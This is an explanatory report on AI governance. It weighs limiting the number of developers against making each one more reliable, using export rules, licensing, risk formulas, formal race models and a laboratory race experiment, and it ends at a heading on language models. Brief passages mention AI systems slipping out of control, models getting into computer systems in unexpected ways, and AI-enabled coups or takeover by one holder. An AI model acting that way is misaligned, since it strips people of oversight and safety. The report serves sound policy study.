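# Fewer powerful actors or more trustworthy ones: two strategies for governing dangerous AI

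## The choice between number and reliability

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe if, for example, a model helped someone make a biological weapon or a system started to act outside anyone's control. Governments and companies can lower that risk in two broad ways. They can reduce the number of actors (companies, governments, groups or people) able to build or run dangerous AI, or they can make each actor less likely to cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. If ten companies could each build a system capable of killing millions of people, a government could try either to reduce the number of companies to five or to halve each company's chance of causing a catastrophe.

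The US government took steps towards both strategies within a fortnight in late 2026. On 19 November a rule came into force that requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This keeps computing power from some companies. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. The audits are meant to make these six more careful without changing the number of companies.

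A government can both limit the number of powerful actors and make them more trustworthy, but these aims can conflict. Restricting access to dangerous capabilities leaves them with a few holders whom others are less able to check. Openness lets many people do the checking, but it also increases the number of people who have to be trustworthy.

### Instruments of restriction and of reliability

A restriction strategy is any measure that lowers the number of actors able to build or run dangerous AI. Most apply to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given time, because new dangers tend to appear in them first.

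Chips are the easiest ingredient to count. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a government that controls their export can refuse them to particular buyers. Companies could get round earlier US limits by renting chips in a third country instead of importing them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to close that route. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the rule's trigger depends on how much computing power a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The amount of computing power and the location of a company's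 headquarters are poor guides to how careful the company is.

Developers can also restrict access themselves by keeping a model's weights private. The weights are the parameters, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. The developer can still sell access through an app or a programming interface, monitor what customers do and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall weights after release. A hosting site can take down its copy, which stops casual users, but determined users will find another copy. Besides chips, US export law had a category for model weights until the November rule removed it.

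Centralisation, the merging of frontier development into one project, would reduce the number of actors the most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies that might eventually absorb the companies' own frontier work. The number of frontier projects would then fall from perhaps four to perhaps one, which the paper acknowledges would concentrate power further. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that it is also unclear whether a merged project would be harder to steal from (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks).

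A reliability strategy is any measure that lowers the chance that a given actor causes a catastrophe. Examples include standards, which set out what a developer must do, and audits, which formally check whether it has done so. The December agreement includes both. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Among other things, the controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

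Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules of this kind should apply to developers rather than models. A 2024 California bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies based on, for example, their yearly spending on AI research. The rules could then also cover conduct that no test of a model would reveal, such as how a company guards its algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

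Security rules make a developer more reliable and also keep down the number of actors. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model becomes a new actor with one of the best models. Bengio and colleagues point out that the thief faces none of the legal and commercial pressure that restrains the company that trained the model. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind up to December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

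Licensing is designed both to reduce the number of actors and to make the remaining ones more reliable. A licence rule forbids an activity unless an authority has approved the actor or the product beforehand. Actors who cannot meet the conditions, or cannot afford to prove that they meet them, drop out. The rest have to behave better than they otherwise would. A drop in accidents after a licensing law therefore does not by itself show whether the licensees improved or there are fewer of them.

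### Building a model and running one

The number of actors depends on what they must be able to do. Building a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US firms that do it at five to ten. Running a finished model costs far less. Anyone the developer accepts as a customer can use a closed model on the developer's terms, and anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without being monitored.

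Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of their misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Publishing a frontier model's weights therefore adds many actors who can run it, though fewer than the word "open" suggests, and hardly any who could train its equal from scratch.

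Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, blurs the line between running a model and building one. Someone who can only use the stronger model can get part of the way to making a rival. Chinese companies that distilled US models on an industrial scale cut both the time and the cost of training a frontier model, according to a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation could therefore undercut chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

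The number of powerful actors also changes without government action. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with developers on a fixed budget, who gain only from better chips and algorithms. It proves that on any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of correct answers on a fixed test, the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks toward zero because both approach the same limit. On a measure without a ceiling, the frontier developers can stay ahead permanently. For well-behaved measures, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of training compute, which is a very slow rate.

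How well restriction can limit the number of dangerous actors depends on whether the harm requires a fixed level of capability or a lead over someone else. If a fixed level of help with biology is enough to make a weapon, poorer actors will eventually get that help, and restriction can delay this but cannot keep the number small. If an attacker has to outdo defenders who have the newest models, the few actors at the frontier may remain the ones to worry about. Both kinds of harm probably exist.

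### Four risks that move in different directions

AI can cause catastrophe through accident or loss of control, misuse by outsiders, racing between developers, or abuse of power by whoever holds the technology. Racing is more a cause than an outcome because it makes the other risks worse.

Misuse by outsiders is the risk that most clearly falls as the number of actors falls. Terrorists and criminals need access to someone's model, and they have fewer to choose from when there are fewer developers and fewer published weights. Open weights are especially important because users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot detect this.

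The risks of accident and loss of control should fall too, if only because there are fewer places for something to go wrong. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a pause in development is easier to arrange among few developers than among many. The size of the effect is disputed. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk more than closed release does. Their co-author organisation Z.AI publishes open models, so it has a stake in that conclusion. However, Barnett and Scher's point is not based on measurement either, but on an argument about coordination.

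Whether having fewer actors reduces racing depends on which ones remain. Two companies that merge stop competing with each other, but merging all the US companies into a government project may well intensify the rivalry between the US and China.

Abuse of power tends to rise as the number of actors falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which almost all power ends up with one country, one company or even one person. It says that AI-controlled armies could make coups more likely, and that very fast economic growth could turn a small early lead into permanent dominance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who calls concentration a catastrophe to also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to claims that wide access must end badly.

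Barnett and Scher rate the risks of several possible futures, including one with many lightly regulated AI companies and one with a single US national project. They consider both reckless, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier development. They rate the risk of misuse as high with many companies and low with a single project. The risk of war is middling with many companies and high with a single project, as is the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. The risk of loss of control is high in both futures, since one hurried project is enough to cause it. These ratings are a matter of judgement, but they show why the number of actors alone cannot determine which future is safer.

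### The basic formula

Suppose there are n actors, and each has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. One actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) extends the same reasoning to a span of many years to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many people can destroy it. The numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for any AI developer.

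| Actors (illustrative figures) | Total risk per year |
| --- | --- |
| Ten at 2% each | 18.3% |
| Five at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Ten at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% |
| The same, after removing one of the 1% actors | 17.0% |
| The same, after removing the 10% actor | 8.6% |
| The same, after bringing the 10% actor down to 1% | 9.6% |

Halving the number of actors reduces the total risk by about as much as halving the risk from each, because when the probabilities are small, the total is close to the number of actors times the risk from each. In Sotos's terms, either change lengthens the median wait for a catastrophe from about three and a half years to about seven. On this simple picture, a government should do whichever is cheaper.

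When some actors are more reckless than others, a policy's effect depends on which ones it touches. Removing a careful actor barely lowers the total risk, while removing the reckless one halves it. Reforming the reckless actor works about as well, so a licence that does either is worth having. A licence so expensive that it drives out a small, careful firm but leaves the reckless giant in place lowers the total only from 17.8% to 17.0%. Likewise, a control that selects companies by size or headquarters helps only to the extent that these correlate with recklessness. In the limiting case, which Sotos describes, a single actor who is certain to cause a catastrophe makes the total risk 100%, however careful the others are.

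A very large number of actors strengthens the case for restriction. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques, as a rough proxy for those who might one day be able to make a civilisation-ending pathogen. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such actors, it would be 251 years. For the larger group to match that through reliability alone, each person's yearly chance would have to be about one in 65 million, which no vetting could establish. These figures are also illustrations, and they apply much better to running cheap, widely available models than to building frontier ones.

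### Where the formula fails

The formula treats failures as independent, but AI developers copy each other's methods, and many products rest on the same few base models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in an open base model passes to everything built on it, and that its developer cannot make anyone install the fix. In the extreme case, if the whole 2% came from one shared flaw that struck every actor at once, the total risk would be 2% a year whether there were ten actors, five or one. Reducing the number of actors would not lower that risk, but fixing the flaw everywhere would eliminate it.

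Changing n can also change p. In race models, competition pushes developers to cut corners. If the number of actors falls from ten to five, the remaining five feel able to slow down, and p halves from 2% to 1%, the illustrative total drops to 4.9%. But competitors and outside researchers also catch mistakes. If the remaining five face less scrutiny and p rises from 2% to 4%, the total is 18.5%, slightly more than with the original ten. A separate effect, the unilateralist's curse, makes a harmful act more likely when many well-meaning actors can each take it alone.

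Abuse of power does not fit the formula, because its probability can grow as n shrinks. Going from five actors at 2% each to a single one lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 2%. But suppose that five actors would fully prevent each other from seizing control, while a single actor would have no rival to stop it. The whole gain would then be lost if the remaining actor had a yearly chance of about 7.8% of using its position to seize control. This figure is again only an illustration, and there is no accepted way to estimate the real one.

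Nobody can observe p, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models show how p would respond to n under stated assumptions, and laboratory races test whether people behave that way. For events that have never happened, especially abuse of power, the evidence is mainly expert surveys and structured arguments. The history of nuclear weapons and other controlled technologies shows whether restriction limits the number of actors in practice, and studies of licensing measure changes in both safety and the number of actors. AI's own record is the only evidence that doesn't rely on analogy, but it is short.

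## Formal models of racing and acting alone

The basic formula treats each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe as a fixed number. In a race, actors partly choose that chance when they decide how much time to spend on precautions, since a slow team may lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this choice. In most versions of the model, adding competitors increases the danger, though in one version it can reduce it.

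### A race to build the first AI

In this model, n teams each try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's s affects this probability, because the other teams never finish.

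The ceiling µ measures how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, that is enough for the weakest possible team to match the strongest. If µ is 6, it closes only a sixth of the gap between them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

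Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same choice, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. This s is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its own choice alone. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

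- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- If the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n and s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is

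1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise.

The more teams there are, the smaller the loss each one expects from its own recklessness. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so its recklessness probably won't matter, but cutting a corner still improves its odds of winning by as much as it would in a smaller race.

With µ = 1, four teams at maximum enmity face a 75% risk of disaster. Halving either the number of teams or the enmity lowers the risk to 50%, and halving both lowers it to zero.

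Enmity, e, is hostility between teams, and a hostile team may still be technically excellent. The result therefore does not show that the number of teams and their reliability are interchangeable. Reliability in this model is s, which the teams choose in response to n, e and µ. An inspector who could force every team to s = 1 would remove the risk whatever the values of n and e.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Merging also lowers n. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows a way to lower enmity while leaving every team in the race. Each firm promises to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. This multiplies the effective enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much the firms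 dislike the causes that get the money. Suppose the four teams above pledge half. If they value the donations as highly as winning (d = 0), the risk falls from 75% to 50%. If they dislike them somewhat (d = 0.4), it falls to 60%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the pledge could be hard to enforce, because the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

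### When more teams make the race safer

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win anyway, so it can be careful, while a weak team can win only if the others are weak too, so it takes more risk. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

When µ is at least en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is

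(en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n).

With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Adding teams makes each team of a given capability less careful. But at these values a disaster requires the winner to be weak, which can only happen if every team is weak, and that becomes very unlikely as the number of teams grows.

This works only where skill matters a lot. With the same enmity but µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. The two effects cancel out when µ is about 3.8.

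The exception also depends on teams not knowing each other's capabilities. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety only as much as it must to stay ahead of its closest rival, and its safety is the gap between them divided by e. With more teams, the second-place team is more likely to be close behind. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk under these conditions is 8.1% for two teams and 18.7% for five, so the exception disappears. AI companies publish test scores and sell their models to each other's staff, so they know a good deal about their rivals' released models, though less about unreleased ones. The exception is therefore a weak argument for having more AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues themselves thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could be kept from knowing each other's capabilities.

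### The unilateralist's curse

A large group can do harm even without the rivalry that racing requires. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of the paper's examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew it until the late 1970s, and each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy harmed democracy.

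Let the true value of an act be V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, one actor wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of them does with probability

1 − F(−V)^N.

This is the basic formula again, except that p now comes from errors of judgement.

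If an act is worth −1 and actors estimate its value with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 15.9% of the time, and at least one of five does so 57.8% of the time. If better information halves the standard deviation to 0.5, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls to 10.9%. Five well-informed actors are then safer than one ordinary actor, and it would take about 38 of them to bring the risk back to 57.8%. Improving judgement can therefore reduce the risk more than drastically cutting the number of actors, provided that the errors stay independent.

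Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy, none of which removes anyone's ability to act. The actors can share their data and reasoning before deciding, although this may be dangerous if the information itself is hazardous. Each actor can also allow for the curse privately. Before going ahead, an actor should consider what the act is probably worth given that everyone else has declined, and should require a higher estimate of its value the larger the group is. In one worked case, the threshold rises from zero for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

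The remaining remedy is to leave the decision to the group, by following existing laws or taking a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on safety guidelines. If the five ordinary actors vote and all obey the majority, the harmful act goes ahead 3.1% of the time, much less often than when a single actor decides alone. However, one actor who ignores the vote can undo this benefit.

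The same arithmetic works against good acts when any one actor can block them. If an act is worth +1 and each of five actors has a veto, at least one of them wrongly blocks it 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. A rule that five authorities must all approve a model would let almost no harmful model through, but on these numbers it would also stop most of the good ones. Under a majority rule, each kind of mistake happens 3.1% of the time.

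Two replies on the forum LessWrong question how much the curse matters. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people treat it as a flaw in any group of independent actors, when rational actors would correct for it. That is true, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, but they doubt that real people can make the correction reliably. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that many dissidents and whistleblowers acted alone and turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their rule might have done net harm in the past, but answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. The historical objection is a good one against a general habit of conformity, but it is weaker for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, because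 one bad case can outweigh many good ones.

Developers with good intentions can also start a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers, each of which may try to reach AGI first to keep the other from building it unsafely. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to rush as the catastrophe it imagines gets worse. The most worried developers then race the hardest, even when their own safety work is inadequate.

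### How carelessness spreads

An extreme member can also set the standard for everyone else. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models which behaviour takes over when developers tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and works k times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

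When the final prize is close and large, developers as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/k. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above

1 − 1/(N × H × k), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

Regulation is useful between these two levels of risk, because everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but the population becomes unsafe. For developers who gain 50% in speed (k = 1.5), this zone runs from a risk of 33% to 78% with two teams, and from 33% to 94% with five. The lower limit doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the upper one rises because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

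If the prize is distant, safe behaviour spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race, so their conclusion doesn't apply to catastrophes that would kill bystanders.

Who competes with whom matters, as well as how many compete. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) reran the model on networks. Unsafe behaviour was about as common when every developer competed with four neighbours as when everyone competed with everyone. It was much rarer when a few developers had very many connections and most had few. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by targeting a well-connected minority of developers. This would make developers more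 reliable without removing any of them. Experiments in which people or language models play race games test some of the behaviour that all these formal models assume.

### When two firms slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed of AI development at every moment, between 0 and 1, and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while at least one firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, but it can then strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's.

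The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing together at speed g. Their choice depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh model as a constant rate of disaster.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. This quantity is the extra profit growth that both get from racing together, and the danger is too small to make them give it up.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. This is the growth that a firm sacrifices by slowing down alone, and the danger is now great enough that slowing down pays even against a rival who keeps racing.
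- Between the two, each firm will slow down if the other does and race if the other races.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but they may still race because neither can bring about pacing alone. This is a coordination problem, and the number of firms stays at two throughout.

Making AI safer can therefore either discourage or encourage racing. Faster progress in safety knowledge (a higher g) makes pacing easier to sustain. But a measure that only reduces the danger of running ahead of that knowledge makes racing more attractive, so the firms may speed up and lose part of the benefit.

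Secrecy also makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it made the race safer in the 2013 model. Suppose a firm can see its rival's capability only after a delay, when the rival deploys its AI model. The rival can then build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, if the danger never gets too high, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities made a race more dangerous because their teams could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so they can use this knowledge to hold each other back. Their model better fits companies that release several AI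 models a year, so it is the better guide to whether transparency would help.

### The price of an early lead

Two other economic models from 2026 also concern the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation can help, but so can limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor, and each works only in some circumstances.

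*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for labs to race. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. It also bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates, because a catastrophe would destroy the other labs' businesses too. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

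A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (the monthly dangers added together) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the labs would weigh the whole hazard and none would gain a lead, so together they would accept any delay that lowered the hazard by more than r, or 0.25%. The table gives the results.

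| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs, one slowing down alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

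Removing the commercial contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count the full hazard of its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share of the gap is 65%.

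These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% risk at full speed comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. The payoffs also leave out income from customers, which partly explains why the common rule nearly stops research and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the delay is limited to 12 months, even the best common rule leaves a 47% risk.

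The effect of the number of labs also depends partly on how the model assigns hazard. Gan's main version divides a fixed hazard among the labs, so adding a lab changes only their incentives. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may respond to more competition by slowing down, but in Gan's calculations total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

Openness removes both reasons to race in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard that its research added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan notes that they also reach foreign rivals. The model leaves out terrorists and criminals, so it doesn't cover how openness affects misuse.

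Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, the voluntary agreement behind the six companies' promise to hire auditors. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If the accord led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring the risk down to 4.1%. A fall of 21 points would still be large, and the model doesn't cover how well auditors catch mistakes, but the result suggests that safety requirements work better with a limit on speed.

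Such a limit would be an agreement between competitors, which competition regulators normally view with suspicion. US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to some joint ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against harm to competition. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on the pace of research or on safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which alone may raise antitrust concerns. A common rule would also need policing, because a lab that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning the prize.

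### The winner's power

All these models simplify in ways that matter for policy. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams differ only by luck, so removing one never means choosing between a careful firm and a reckless one. Catastrophe comes only from the developers, so the number of outsiders who could misuse a finished model has no effect.

The 2013 model's most important omission is what the winner does with its power. A team that builds a safe AI and uses it to rule everyone else counts as having succeeded. Rival teams' fear of this can be modeled as enmity, but its only effect is to make them cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

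This omission favours mergers. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners, so its risk in the 2013 model is zero. In Gan's model, a single lab would choose the same pace as three labs under a common rule, with the same 6% risk. If only a lab without rivals could abuse its position, and such abuse would be as bad as any other catastrophe, then on Gan's main figures a monopoly would be safer than a three-way race as long as its chance of abusing its power was below about 73%. With the lower starting risk of 25%, the limit would be about 22%. Any chance of abuse would make the monopoly worse than an enforceable common rule.

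That calculation assumes that several labs can stay powerful at once. If the first very capable AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, even a race between ten teams ends with one in unchecked control. Reducing the number of teams would then affect how carefully they built the AI and who was likely to own it, but it wouldn't prevent that outcome.

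## Laboratory races and opinion surveys

Formal models of racing assume that developers take whatever risks benefit them. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, but only with small stakes. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built an online race for two players. The race follows the kind of model that Han and others used in 2019 to study how carelessness spreads among developers.

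### A two-company race with human players

Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move took the company forward one step, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Players also earned points in each round:

| Points for you | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

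The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan around a known ending. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Unsafe moves also raised the risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of a player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. A player in the 60% condition who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied faced the risk, so a reckless player who lost the race kept the points.

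In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points in the 10% condition, but only 27 in the 60% condition and 7 in the 90% condition. However, a player who makes a single Unsafe move against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 points even in the 90% condition.

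Between June 2024 and July 2025, the researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would play more safely in the 90% condition than in the 60% condition. The data didn't support this, and from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both conditions.

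Theory had suggested a large difference between the conditions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment. In the model, players tend to copy whoever earns more. When this tendency is strong, the model predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time in the 60% condition and 2% in the 90% condition. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the copying much weaker and add more random behaviour to fit the real results better.

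The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. Players in that condition chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of players in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer statistically clear once the analysis accounts for players' backgrounds and the links between moves within a pair. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a larger personal risk makes people more careful.

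A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict Unsafe play either. The experiment measured it before the race by having each player choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain payment to a coin flip between a very small payment and a large one. If appetite for risk doesn't predict recklessness among company leaders, a regulator could not make developers much more reliable by checking that cautious people run them.

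### How players reacted to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also chose Unsafe somewhat more often later.

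These patterns don't prove that one player's recklessness caused the other's, since both players were reacting to the same history. Some pairs may also have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for this, the link with the rival's last move is less than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because Unsafe moves had put them ahead.

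If developers copy each other's recklessness, making one of them more careful could make its rivals more careful too, and the total risk would fall by more than the basic formula implies. Removing a reckless developer could have the same effect. The experiment can't compare these options, because every race had two players and the researchers varied only the size of the personal risk. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people outside the race. Company leaders also have far more than £2 at stake, and they answer to boards, courts and the public.

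### Language models in the same race

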